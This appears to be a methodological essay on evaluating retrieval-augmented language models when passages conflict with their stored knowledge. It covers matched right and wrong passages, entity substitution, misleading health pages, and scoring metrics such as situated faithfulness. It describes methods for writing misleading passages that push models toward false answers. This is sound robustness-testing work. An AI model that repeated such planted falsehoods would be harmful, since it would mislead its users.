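Scattered answers can have more than one cause. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) separates how often a fact appears in the training data from whether the data give one stable answer or several competing ones. It estimates the first from Wikipedia page views and the second from how often editors change the fact in Wikidata. A model's memory of a current prime minister's name may be unstable even though the name appears very often in the training data.

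### The denominator

Knowledgeable-R1 shows how much the choice of questions can change a score. The table covers Qwen2.5-7B on multi-conflict passages, in which every link in the chain of facts is false. GRPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method used for comparison.

| True answers with wrong passages | All 608 questions | 157 known questions | 451 other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.06% | 19.75% | 4.0% |
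| After GRPO | 19.74% | 46.50% | 10.42% |
| After Knowledgeable-R1 | 37.34% | 79.62% | 22.62% |

The question counts are the ones that fit the published percentages, and the 4.0% follows from them. They also imply that "known" means known to the untrained model, which answered 25.82% of the questions without a passage. The overall score is the average of the other two, weighted by the number of questions:

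0.258 × 79.62 + 0.742 × 22.62 ≈ 37.3

The 37.34% and 79.62% figures come from the same replies. The first estimates how often a user would get a true answer if every passage were wrong and the questions resembled these. The second estimates how often the model keeps an answer it already had. Neither can replace the other, and a paper that reports only the second leaves out 102 of the 227 true answers.

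Scoring models on all questions favours those that know more. Suppose two models each keep 80% of their correct answers when a wrong passage contradicts them, and get every other question wrong. If one knows 25% of the answers and the other 75%, they score 20% and 60%, although they resist equally well. Li and colleagues warn of the opposite bias in tests that reward agreement with the passage, where a shared set of questions may favour models that know less because they have less knowledge to set aside.

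Counting only the questions each model can already answer removes this advantage but scores the models on different questions. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) avoids this by keeping only questions that every tested model repeatedly answers correctly without the passage. This makes the comparison fair but limits it to questions that even the weakest model can answer, and adding another weak model can shrink the shared set.

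Sorting questions into known and unknown by a single reply adds a bias. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. After one closed-book run, the evaluator will label about 50 of them known. If the evaluator asks those 50 again, the model will miss about 25, even without a passage. If the second run includes wrong passages, the evaluator will wrongly attribute those errors to the passages. The evaluator can measure this effect by repeating the closed-book test on the questions labelled known.

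### Can a wrong passage help?

Huang and colleagues state that accuracy with wrong passages cannot exceed closed-book accuracy, because a wrong passage can't help a model with a question it cannot answer. This is true of any model that always gives either its closed-book answer or the passage's answer, since both are wrong on such a question. But a real model can also give a third answer, and a closed-book test may not elicit everything it has stored, so its accuracy with wrong passages could exceed that limit.

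Their own results include an exception. On ClashEval questions, GPT-4o mini scored 20.0% closed-book and 25.3% with wrong passages when the prompt warned that the passage might be incorrect. The percentages are consistent with a set of 300 questions, which would make the difference about 16 answers. Some of this could be noise. The threshold rule described above can only choose between the two existing answers, so it should never exceed the ceiling, yet it did so by two to six answers with three models. Grading errors or imperfect passages could account for an excess that small, but a difference of 16 is harder to explain that way.

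The excess is larger in the Knowledgeable-R1 study. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* reports these scores for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Version | No passage | Wrong passage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.92% | 13.47% |
| After GRPO | 31.48% | 26.94% |
| After Knowledgeable-R1 | 36.70% | 43.94% |

With wrong passages, the trained model scored 43.94%, which is 7.2 points above its own closed-book accuracy. Comparing that score with the untrained model's 25.92% would exaggerate the gap, because training also improved the closed-book answers. The percentages are consistent with a set of 594 questions, which means the trained model correctly answered at least 43 questions with a wrong passage that it missed with no passage.

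True facts left in the passages are a likely cause. The caption calls these questions multi-conflict, but the main results table lists 43.94% under multi-hop, and the untrained model's scores also match that column. Bi and colleagues built the two sets differently, and in multi-hop passages they falsified one link and kept the rest factual. For the question about Bobby Moore's head of state, such a passage could correctly identify him as a British citizen and then name a false monarch. A model that knew Charles III was the British monarch but didn't know Moore's nationality could then answer correctly by rejecting only the second claim. If the false link came first and gave Moore's citizenship as American, the true facts after it would be about the wrong country and wouldn't help.

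This can't happen in multi-conflict passages, where every link is false. Testing the trained model closed-book on those questions would be a useful check. If its score were close to the 37.34% it achieved with wrong passages, the leftover links would be the best explanation for the excess on multi-hop questions.

A passage may also help the model recall what it already knows. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, and it answered incorrectly. It correctly named Birendra when they added facts about earlier kings that did not reveal the answer. Filler text of similar length didn't help. Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models could reproduce 95–98% of facts when given the source text leading up to the answer, far more than they recalled from questions alone. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because a fact counted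 as stored if the model succeeded on either of two prompts, but as recalled only if it answered all four questions correctly. Still, a ConFiQA passage is mostly a true description with a few names replaced, so it could provide similar cues.

Before training, the wrong passages rarely helped Qwen. It gave true answers to only 4.0% of the multi-conflict questions and about 7% of the multi-hop questions it had missed closed-book. Perhaps the cues become useful only once a model has learned to doubt the passage's answer. A simpler possibility is that the passage shows what form of answer the grader expects, which matters because the study required exact matches.

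An evaluator can test these explanations with a third condition that uses the same passage with every statement of the false answer removed. If accuracy also rises above the closed-book level in this condition, the surrounding text is helping. For multi-hop questions, separately reporting which link was false is also useful.

### When known questions are the easy ones

The two accuracies on conflict questions come from different sets of questions, and those sets often differ in more than what the model knows.

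The clearest difference between known and unknown questions is that known ones tend to be about more famous subjects. Of the facts Gemini 3 Pro had stored, it directly recalled 84.6% of those from the most visited Wikipedia pages in Calderon and colleagues' sample and 63.3% of those from the least visited. A false statement is also easier to recognise when it is about the capital of France than when it is about an obscure footballer. A model might therefore score well at both following correct passages and resisting wrong ones only because the wrong passages were about famous subjects and the correct ones were about subjects on which it had no strong prior answer.

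Topic can have the same effect. If the known questions are mostly about birthplaces and the unknown ones mostly about sports teams, the evaluator is comparing facts that never change with facts that change every season. Matching the two groups by type of fact and by page views helps, as does reporting the results for each type. If matching leaves too few questions, the evaluator should at least publish the make-up of both groups.

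### When the passage is newer than the key

An outdated answer key can reverse the labels. Suppose the key still lists Soto as a Padre, the model remembers the same, and the passage correctly reports his move to the Mets. The evaluator will record from the closed-book answer that the model knows the fact, and will label the passage wrong. The model will then lose a point for being misled if it accepts the correction, or gain a point for robustness if it repeats its old answer.

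When an old benchmark is paired with fresh search results, its answers may be out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) examined five widely used factuality benchmarks and found that a considerable portion of their samples were outdated. The safest remedy is to check every answer against a current source on the day of retrieval. If that is impractical, an evaluator can start with the questions on which several models switch from the benchmark's answer to the same different answer after reading the passage, because the new answer may be correct.

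Putting a date in the question also helps. The correct answer to "Which team did Soto play for in 2025?" stays the same however old the answer key is, and the date can help a model that has stored both teams choose the later one. The closed-book question and the passage question should include the same date, because otherwise a change in the answer may come from the date rather than the passage.

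## Writing right and wrong passages for the same questions

Once an evaluator has a dated answer key and a closed-book answer to each question, the safest design is to write two passages per question, one right and one wrong, that match in length, style and apparent source. If all the right passages came from encyclopedias and all the wrong ones from forums, a model could score well on both just by favoring encyclopedias.

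### One question, two passages

Take the question "Which team did Juan Soto play for in 2025?" A matched pair might read as follows:

- Right passage: "Juan Soto played for the New York Mets in 2025. The outfielder had signed a long-term contract with the club the previous December. He played his home games in Queens."
- Wrong passage: "Juan Soto played for the Chicago White Sox in 2025. The outfielder had signed a long-term contract with the club the previous December. He played his home games on the South Side."

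The wrong passage changes the team and where it plays, the only other detail that depends on the team. If an evaluator replaced only the team's name, the passage would have the White Sox playing in Queens, and a model could reject it for that reason without knowing anything about Soto.

The model answers the question twice, once with each passage. What each reply tests depends on the closed-book answer.

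| Closed-book answer | With the Mets passage | With the White Sox passage |
|---|---|---|
| Padres | Does the model accept a correction? | Does it accept a false update just as readily? |
| Mets | Can it read the passage and answer in the right format? | Does it resist a false passage? |

Writing a right and a wrong passage for the same question is worthwhile, even though one question still can't test both following and resisting on the same model. When the evaluator counts all questions, accuracy with right passages and accuracy with wrong passages are measured on the same set, so the wrong passages can't end up on harder questions by chance. The wrong passage also helps the evaluator interpret a correction. If a model changes "Padres" to "Mets" after reading the right passage, but switches to "White Sox" just as easily after reading the wrong one, the correction is weak evidence of judgement.

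### Swapping the answer

Entity substitution is the most popular way to make a wrong passage, according to the 2024 review *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues automated it with a program that finds questions whose answer is a person, place, organisation, date or number, and replaces every mention of the answer in the passage. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany in April 1917.

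The replacement answer can come from several sources. For the question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?", the original passage names Saint Peter as the guard. The table shows who or what replaced him, and how people rated 80 to 100 passages of each type.

| Replacement | Example | Grammatical | Readers found the intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |
| Another name for the same answer | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
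| Same type, from another question | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Same type, chosen by popularity | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Different type | the United Nations | 16% | not measured |

The method takes little effort and barely changes a passage's length or style, but the rest of the passage still describes the original answer. Taiwan was under Japanese rule in 1917, so a model could doubt the declaration of war without remembering that the original answer was Germany. Swaps can also break a passage's grammar, which can lower scores by itself, according to the review.

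Longpre and colleagues tested T5, an early language model from Google, on questions it had answered correctly with the original passage. When they replaced the answer in the passage with a different one, the version they had trained on Natural Questions usually gave the new answer no more than half the time, and many of its replies matched neither answer. They took this as a sign that the conflict had destabilised the model, but the replacements could have had the same effect by damaging the passages.

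### Having a language model write the passage

A language model can adjust the details that a simple swap leaves unchanged. For several of their datasets, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o alter a right passage so that it led to a wrong answer. They then had to filter out words such as "fake" and "imaginary", which would have revealed that the passage was false.

Wallat and colleagues had one model, Qwen-3-14B, write both the right and the wrong passages, each three or four sentences long. They decided against using whole Wikipedia pages as right passages because these differ too much from short generated paragraphs. They checked 50 passages of each kind by hand, and all 100 gave the intended answer.

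Still, the model paraphrased a Wikipedia page for each right passage, but for a wrong one it had little more than the question and the false answer, so it invented the rest. One wrong passage moves the footballer Gianluca Gaetano to Atalanta and credits him with helping the club win the Italian league in 2025–26. The researchers took their facts from a copy of Wikidata dated 3 December 2025, when that season was less than half over. A model that had the date could reject the passage without information about which club Gaetano played for. It would be safer to write the right passage first and then have the model change only what depends on the answer.

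When the answer is a number, the evaluator can also control how wrong the passage is. ClashEval, for example, changes the correct number by progressively larger amounts.

### Errors that people really made

Invented errors may not resemble the ones a search engine finds. Huang and colleagues built RedditQA from false claims on Reddit, the forum site behind the glue advice. The first steps were automatic:

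1. A claim detector went through summaries of Reddit posts and kept those with significant factual claims.
2. GPT-4o judged whether each claim might be inaccurate.
3. For each doubtful claim, GPT-4o wrote a multiple-choice question with the true answer, the post's answer and two other false options.
4. Another model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, checked that the post really supported the false answer.

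People then checked that each question made sense on its own, that a reliable source supported the true answer, and that the post's answer was false. They saved the supporting text as the right passage. They repaired faulty items where they could and discarded the others, which left 226 questions, 176 of them for testing.

One post claims that Australia permanently resettles 80,000 refugees a year. GPT-4o wrote a question asking for the annual number "based on the latest data", so its answer would soon have gone out of date. The annotators changed the question to cover 2010–2020 and turned the options into ranges, with "10,000 to 20,000" as the true answer. The evidence they attached lists 20,022 visas for 2012–13 and 21,968 for 2016–17, both above that range, but the question still works because the post's figure is so far off. They discarded another question, about the price of storage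 upgrades for Apple's MacBook Air, because the answer depended on the date, the model and the country.

RedditQA's right and wrong passages differ in style because the wrong ones are forum posts and the right ones come from authoritative sources. Huang and colleagues also made wrong passages in other styles for the same questions, which helps show how much style matters. Llama-3-8B answered 76.7% of the test questions correctly with no passage. It scored 9.7% with the original posts and 11.4% with altered copies of the right passages, a difference of three questions. It scored 3.4% with encyclopedia-style articles containing made-up citations and 16.5% with personal anecdotes. After the researchers trained the model to weigh its own knowledge against the passage, it scored between 71.6% and 76.7% in every style.

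For health questions, expert assessors have already sorted real web pages into helpful and harmful ones. A helpful page is credible and useful and agrees with the medical consensus, while a harmful one contradicts the consensus. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) took these pages from TREC, a series of search-engine evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It used 22 questions from 2020 about COVID-19 and 27 from 2021 about other treatments, such as duct tape for warts, and gave each model one page at a time. The table shows the percentage of all questions that received a true answer.

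| Model | Other health: no page | Helpful | Harmful | COVID-19: no page | Helpful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 98.2 | 37.7 | 86.3 | 95.3 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 98.7 | 43.4 | 86.3 | 94.8 | 80.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4 | 97.4 | 36.0 | 86.3 | 92.8 | 66.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.0 | 92.6 | 33.7 | 86.3 | 92.8 | 62.0 |
| Phi-4 | 66.7 | 96.5 | 34.8 | 95.3 | 93.3 | 63.7 |
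| Llama-3-8B | 81.6 | 93.9 | 38.3 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 57.9 |

All six models resisted harmful pages about COVID-19 far better than those about other treatments. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers put more effort into training models on COVID-19. GPT-4.1 did about equally well on both subjects without a page, so knowledge alone doesn't explain its gap. The pages on the two subjects also came from different collections, which may explain some of the difference. The figures are less precise than the 175 harmful pages on other treatments suggest, because those pages cover only 27 questions, and a model misled by one page will probably be misled by others on the same question.

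Amirshahi and colleagues also tested six sets of machine-written harmful pages from earlier research. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the same 27 questions depended heavily on the method used to write the pages.

| Wrong page | True answers, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase of a harmful page | 62.9% |
| Harmful page rewritten in a new style | 60.7% |
| Real harmful page | 37.7% |
| Helpful page with its claims reversed | 34.5% |
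| New page modelled on harmful pages about other questions | 20.5% |
| New page modelled on harmful pages about the same question | 6.1% |
| New page written from scratch to support the false answer | 4.4% |

An evaluator could make GPT-4.1 look fairly robust or almost defenceless by choosing which row to report. The reversed helpful page comes closest to a matched pair because it starts from the helpful page's text. The top two rows need some caution. Paraphrases misled the model less often than real harmful pages did, perhaps because the rewriting softened the false claims. If some paraphrases no longer made the false claim, a true answer would not show resistance. Evaluators need to check that every wrong passage still supports the false answer, as RedditQA does.

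The wording of the question also affects accuracy. When GPT-4.1 was given no page, its accuracy on other treatments fell from 88.9% to 66.7% if the question leaned towards the false answer, so both halves of a pair should use the same neutral wording.

### Right passages that contradict memory

Wrong passages are easy to produce because replacing a detail in a true statement almost always makes it false. Right passages that contradict what the model has learned are harder to produce because they require a fact the model has learned incorrectly.

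One way to find suitable questions is to test the model closed-book, keep the questions it gets wrong, and write a true passage for each. Many models miss plenty of questions. For example, GPT-OSS-120B missed 43% of Wallat and colleagues' questions about stable facts. But many wrong answers are probably guesses, which a model changes easily, and the questions that better models still miss tend to be obscure.

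The other source is facts that changed after the model's training data ended. The model may strongly favor the old answer because it used to be true. Even with a true passage, GPT-OSS-120B correctly answered only 63.7% of all questions about changed facts. True passages raised accuracy more on changed facts than on stable ones, but the models started with far lower accuracy on changed facts, which left more room for improvement.

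Wallat and colleagues found changed facts by searching Wikidata for entries with a start date or event date in 2025. Comparing an old copy of the database with a new one wouldn't have been enough, because contributors also keep editing entries about the past. The final set has 2,350 questions. Without a passage, GPT-OSS-120B answered 11.5% of them correctly and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered 5.5%.

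A new fact doesn't always replace an old one. In this set, 441 questions ask which award a person received. Someone who won a prize in 2025 may have won others earlier, so a model that names an earlier prize gives a true answer that doesn't match the answer key. Adding the year to the question would fix most of these questions.

Evaluators also need to check the false answers against the model's memory. For Soto, Qwen-3-14B chose the San Diego Padres as the false team, which is also the outdated answer in the researchers' example of a model's memory. If a model remembers the Padres, this passage doesn't conflict with its memory, and the evaluator can't tell which of the two it followed when it answers "Padres".

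Questions of this kind stop being useful as newer models learn the answers. Wallat and colleagues designed their dataset so that others can regenerate it from a newer copy of Wikidata.

### Giving right passages the same edits

If an evaluator edits only the wrong passages, a model can reject them by detecting the edits. Suppose a model rejects 90% of passages that look edited and 5% of those that don't, and gives its closed-book answer whenever it rejects one. On conflict questions, it scores 95% with untouched right passages and 90% with edited wrong ones, so it seems to tell right from wrong very well. If the evaluator edits the right passages too, accuracy on them falls to 10%. The two accuracies then add up to 100%, which is no better than following passages at random.

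The control is a right passage that has been edited in the same way but is still true. For entity substitution, the edit can swap in another name for the same person, as when Longpre and colleagues changed "Saint Peter" to "Simon Peter", as long as the grader accepts both names. Readers rated these passages about as grammatical as those with an answer from another question (86% and 84%), which makes the comparison fair.

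When a language model writes the wrong passages, the same model can be told to rewrite the right ones without changing their content. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a similar control for images. The researchers told an image editor either to remove an object or to leave the content alone. Removing an object shifted a model's answers much more than editing the image without changing its content, so traces left by the editor could not explain the whole effect.

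*ChainCheck* (2026) applies the idea to questions that need two linked passages. For example, one passage might name a film's director and the other give that director's birthplace. To break the link, the researchers would change the director's name in the second passage only. In the control, they would change it in both, so the passages are edited but still fit together. Every broken pair contains an edit, so they can't measure whether a broken link would have a different effect in unedited text. Evaluators who invent wrong passages have the same problem. Collections of real errors, such as RedditQA and the TREC pages, can help with this.

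A quick test for other giveaways is to blank out the answer and any details that depend on it, then ask another model which passages are false. If the model does better than chance, something else in the passages distinguishes the false ones.

The opposite mistake is to write a test that no model could pass, such as one made entirely of plausible false updates like the White Sox passage. Wrong passages test judgement only if the model knows the true answer or the passage contains a clue that it may be wrong, such as an old date or an impossible claim.

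### How the type and severity of an error change the score

In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) compared several kinds of error on the same questions. They turned multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 academic subjects, into short reference articles stating the correct answer. Claude 3 Haiku then altered each article in four ways, at three levels of severity. For each question, a search returned five articles from one altered set. Each set had only one article per question, so the others were normally about something else.

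The table gives the percentage of true answers on 700 questions, averaged over the three levels.

| Article | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 86.7 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Unaltered | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Off-topic sentences added | 99.3 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Digits changed in the answer | 96.2 | 92.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
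| Contradicting statement added | 89.2 | 51.0 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Answer replaced | 74.7 | 52.2 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |

The five models scored within 1.4 points of one another with unaltered articles. When the answers in the articles were replaced, Opus 4.6 was 45 points ahead of Qwen3-32B, although Qwen did better without any article.

Yang and colleagues measure each model's loss relative to its score with the unaltered articles, and Llama loses the most, at 71.4 points. Relative to its score with no article, Llama loses only 15.1 points, less than any model except Opus 4.6, which loses 3.9. Llama knew few of the answers to begin with, so it had fewer correct answers to lose. Qwen loses 53.2 points relative to its no-article score, which better reflects how much correct knowledge it gave up.

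Off-topic sentences and changed digits leave the correct option's letter in place, so these articles serve as a partial control. Claude 3 Haiku edited them too, and every model still averaged above 88%, so Haiku's editing style alone is unlikely to explain the sharp drop in the last two rows. The control is only partial because neither edit resembles replacing one answer with another. The template may also give a clue, because an asterisk marks the correct option in the unaltered articles. Anyone reusing the benchmark should check that the asterisk moves when the answer changes.

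Severity made little difference when Haiku replaced the answer. Haiku was supposed to choose the most confusable false option at the subtle level and a clearly inferior one at the obvious level, but no model's accuracy varied by more than three points across levels. The models may follow the article no matter how implausible its answer is. Or the levels may barely differ, since each question has only three false options and nobody checked Haiku's choices for severity.

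For added contradictions, severity meant how confidently the new statement contradicted the original. Sonnet 4 scored 55.7% when the statement was hedged, 41.1% at the middle level and 56.1% when it was blunt. Three other models also scored lowest at the middle level, though some of their differences could be chance, and Opus 4.6 stayed between 88% and 90%. Blunt contradictions may be easier to notice. These articles contain both the true and the false answer, so they test how a model handles an inconsistent document as well as whether it can resist a false one.

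### When several passages disagree

Search tools usually supply more than one relevant passage. For *Benchmarking LLM’s Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*, Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026) collected 1,814 real questions with an average of 9.58 web paragraphs each, and 57.2% of the questions had explicit contradictions. A model with several passages can compare them with one another, rather than only checking one passage against its memory, so it may find the true answer without having known it.

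Adding a right passage can undo some of the damage from a wrong one. When the general health questions leaned towards the true answer, GPT-4.1 got 1.7% of them right with a page written from scratch to mislead. When Amirshahi and colleagues added a helpful page, accuracy rose to 39.1% with the helpful page first and 45.0% with it second. But accuracy was only about 4% when eight of ten text segments came from such misleading pages and two from helpful ones.

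*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports a more gradual test, in which the researchers swapped the answer in a growing share of the passages.

| Passages with a swapped answer | Original answer | Swapped answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67.4% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 45.5% | 27.5% |
| 75% | 21.9% | 48.8% |
| 100% | 0% | 68.1% |

The model's answers roughly follow the majority of passages, but at an even split it gives the original answer more often. Memory is probably not the reason, because the model never gave the original answer when every passage contained the swap. The altered passages may have been less convincing, and a single-passage test without an editing control would also fail to detect this.

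Yang and colleagues let the search draw on all versions of their articles at once. About 79% of the retrieved articles were altered, yet Opus 4.6 scored 95.0% and Qwen3-32B 81.6%. The test was easier than the 79% suggests, because only one of the four types of alteration removes the correct answer. If the search returned all four types equally often, about a fifth of the retrieved articles would have supported only the false answer. Anyone who mixes passages should report how many support each answer and how many are copies of the same source.

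When passages conflict, the best reply is sometimes to report the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues score whether a model groups the conflicting answers, covers all of them and gives the reasons behind each. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both had substantial room for improvement.

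## Scoring the answers and computing both rates

Suppose a passage wrongly credits Anne Archer with singing "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", a song by Tami Lynn. A model that reads the passage and is asked to name the singer can reply in four ways.

| Reply | Category |
|---|---|
| Tami Lynn | true answer |
| Anne Archer | passage's false answer |
| any other name | other error |
| "I don't know" | abstention |

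When the passage is correct, its answer is the true one, so the first two categories merge. The evaluator then needs to check whether the model repeats its closed-book answer. Every reply therefore has to be compared with the true answer, the passage's answer and the closed-book answer.

### Sorting the replies

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gives the song example and shows how much the categories matter. Setiawan tested three small models on 532 questions. Each prompt contained five passages, one edited to support a false answer and four with no answer. Each model was given every question under five policies, ranging from a prompt that never mentioned abstention to a check against the model's closed-book answer, for a total of 7,980 replies. The models answered in 2,350 of these and abstained in the rest.

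| Outcome | Share of the 2,350 answers | Share of all 7,980 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Passage's false answer | 59.6% | 17.6% |
| Other error | 36.2% | 10.7% |
| True answer | 4.3% | 1.3% |
| Abstention | – | 70.6% |

If the grader records only whether the model repeated the planted name, the other errors, which made up more than a third of the answers, count as successful resistance. Checking only whether each answer is true would not show that most of the errors came straight from the passage.

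The 4.3% is weak evidence that the models can hardly resist misleading context, because they had little chance to do better. They answered only 12.0% of these questions correctly without passages, and the basic prompts told them to use only the provided context. Setiawan counts even correct answers as failures, because the test measures whether a model notices unreliable context, and only an abstention shows that.

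An evaluation should measure abstentions with correct passages as well as misleading ones. When told to abstain if the context was insufficient, the models still answered 41.6% of the questions with misleading passages. The check against the closed-book answer cut that to 13.3%, but with correct passages it also made the models abstain on 49.8% of the questions they had been able to answer.

The share of other errors also depends on the answer format. *MisleadQA* (2026) gives models a list of options, and its results for six models contain almost no such errors.

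| Passage | True answer | Passage's false answer or lure | Abstention | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 98.68% | 0.57% | 0.16% | 0.59% |
| Wrong | 17.90% | 75.38% | 6.43% | 0.29% |

The first row covers all 959 questions, but the second covers only a subset chosen for each model. When the prompt required faithfulness to the context, the share of true answers with correct passages fell to 91.26%. An evaluator who saw only that figure might conclude that the models misread the passages.

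### Scores that combine both sides

Yu, Zhang and Feng (2024), in *Truth-Aware Context Selection*, define two rates and take their mean:

- *Acceptance* is the share of true replies among questions that the model got wrong closed-book and then received true information about.
- *Resistance* is the share of true replies among questions that the model got right closed-book and then received false information about.
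- The *disturbance adaptation rate* is (acceptance + resistance) / 2.

The first two are accuracy when the passage is right and accuracy when it is wrong, measured on conflict questions where only one source is right. If the model always gives one of the two answers, the mean of these accuracies is 50% whether it always follows the passage, always ignores it or chooses at random.

| Model and questions | Acceptance | Resistance | Mean |
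|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B, ConflictQA | 97.4 | 12.2 | 54.8 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B, TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 13.7 | 45.0 |
| Mistral 7B, TruthfulQA | 75.4 | 22.6 | 49.0 |
| Mistral 7B with a filter, TruthfulQA | 44.9 | 89.6 | 67.2 |

On TruthfulQA, Llama did worse than blind choice. It adopted false statements about 86% of the time and true statements only 76% of the time. Because the questions had two options, its failures to resist were mostly cases of adopting the false statement. This result is plausible because the dataset is built around popular misconceptions, so its false statements sound more convincing than the true ones.

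In the last row, the filter, which masks the parts of the context it classifies as false, raised Mistral's mean by 18 points, but the model then accepted fewer than half of the corrections it needed. On such questions, the filter would make results worse for someone whose passages are nearly always right, so both rates should appear next to the mean.

Huang and colleagues average the two accuracies over all questions instead, and call the result situated faithfulness:

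*SF = (accuracy with right passages + accuracy with wrong passages) / 2*

A model that always follows the passage still scores 50%, but one that always ignores it now scores its closed-book accuracy, because it gives the same answers in both conditions. The table gives averages over six datasets, with the passage simply placed in the prompt. The ceiling is the mean of 100% and the closed-book accuracy, assuming that a wrong passage never helps.

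| Model | Always ignoring the passage | Measured *SF* | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.8 | 53.9 | 85.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0 | 51.7 | 79.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.4 | 51.0 | 73.7 |

The three models score within three points of one another and close to the 50% for always following. GPT-4o would have gained 17 points by never reading a passage, while Llama would have lost almost four. A paper that reports *SF* without the closed-book accuracy leaves readers unable to see this. (Huang and colleagues report both, and they also test ways of raising the score.)

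The choice of questions can also change a single model's mean. Over all TruthfulQA questions, Llama 2-Chat scored 88.8% with true information and 10.3% with false information, for a mean of 49.6%. On conflict questions, its mean was 45.0%.

A stricter approach gives credit for a question only if the model succeeds on every version of it. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) does this for differently worded questions about the same facts. One wording asks whether a legal problem is a "courts" question, another asks whether it is a "consumer" question, and others negate the claim. On multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 58.8% per question but got every version right for only 31.1% of the underlying cases. On yes/no questions, it averaged 61.0% but never got every version of a case right.

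Each yes/no case had more than 54 versions, and a model failed the whole case if it got one version wrong, so the strict score of zero is less striking than it looks. Kim and colleagues therefore also calculate the strict score a model would get if its errors were independent, by multiplying its accuracies on the individual versions. The observed scores were nearly always higher than the calculated ones, so the errors clustered in particular cases.

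The same approach works for passages, with two versions per question. The strict score can only be computed from the paired replies, because the two accuracies alone do not determine it. On ClashEval questions, GPT-4o answered 84.7% correctly with right passages and 24.7% with wrong ones. The share it got right both times could be anywhere from 9.4% to 24.7%, and would be about 20.9% if the two results were independent.

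Strict scoring gives a zero to a model that always follows the passage, but it doesn't detect a model that always ignores it. GPT-4o's closed-book accuracy on these questions was 39.0%, so it would have scored higher by ignoring every passage than it could have by reading them. For questions the model can't answer closed-book, it is more useful to test whether it accepts the correct passage and avoids repeating the wrong passage's answer.

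### ClashEval

ClashEval (2024) tested models that are now long out of date, but it reports all the outcomes needed to calculate both rates. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o write questions from web pages and then altered the answers in the text. The paper gives a total of 1,294 questions, although its counts for the six domains add up to 1,278.

| Domain | Questions | Wrong versions of each | Change to the answer |
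|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dosages | 249 | 10 | multiplied by 0.1 to 10 |
| News from March 2024 | 238 | 10 | multiplied by 0.1 to 10 |
| Olympic records | 191 | 10 | multiplied by 0.1 to 10 |
| Years | 200 | 10 | moved by up to 100 years |
| Names | 200 | 3 | slight, significant or comical |
| Places | 200 | 3 | slight, significant or comical |

For example, "Miami" might become "Fort Lauderdale", the fictitious "Marisole" or the absurd "Miameme". The prompt included an instruction to answer the question using the retrieved context.

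One drug question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. The reference answer is 30 mg, and GPT-4o's closed-book answer was 20 mg. GPT-4o switched to the document's figure when it was 30 or 45, but kept its wrong answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300.

Some of the comical versions revealed the correct answer. GPT-4o's closed-book answer did not name Whitney Jones's partner at a 2007 tennis tournament. When the document gave the name as "Sandy Bubbleyumya", GPT-4o correctly answered Sandy Gumulya, a name that was not in the document. Clues like this may help explain why GPT-4o mini, when warned that the passage might be incorrect, did better on ClashEval questions with wrong passages than with none.

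The published rates leave out such cases because they cover only questions where exactly one source was right. In the table, "Memory" means the model's closed-book answer.

| Model | Right passage: passage's answer | memory | neither | Wrong passage: memory | passage's answer | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.901 | 0.042 | 0.057 | 0.585 | 0.313 | 0.102 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.881 | 0.051 | 0.068 | 0.436 | 0.401 | 0.163 |
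| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.860 | 0.074 | 0.066 | 0.388 | 0.490 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 0.903 | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.327 | 0.608 | 0.065 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.841 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.237 | 0.626 | 0.137 |
| Llama-3 | 0.793 | 0.041 | 0.166 | 0.208 | 0.529 | 0.263 |

The first and fourth columns of figures show the two accuracies on conflict questions. GPT-4o and Claude Opus score almost the same when the passages are right, but Claude Opus scores 26 points higher when they are wrong.

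Claude Opus's headline accuracy in the paper is 74.3%, the mean of 0.901 and 0.585. The other models' accuracies are calculated the same way. This equal weighting corresponds to each source being right half the time, so a different share of correct passages would give a different score.

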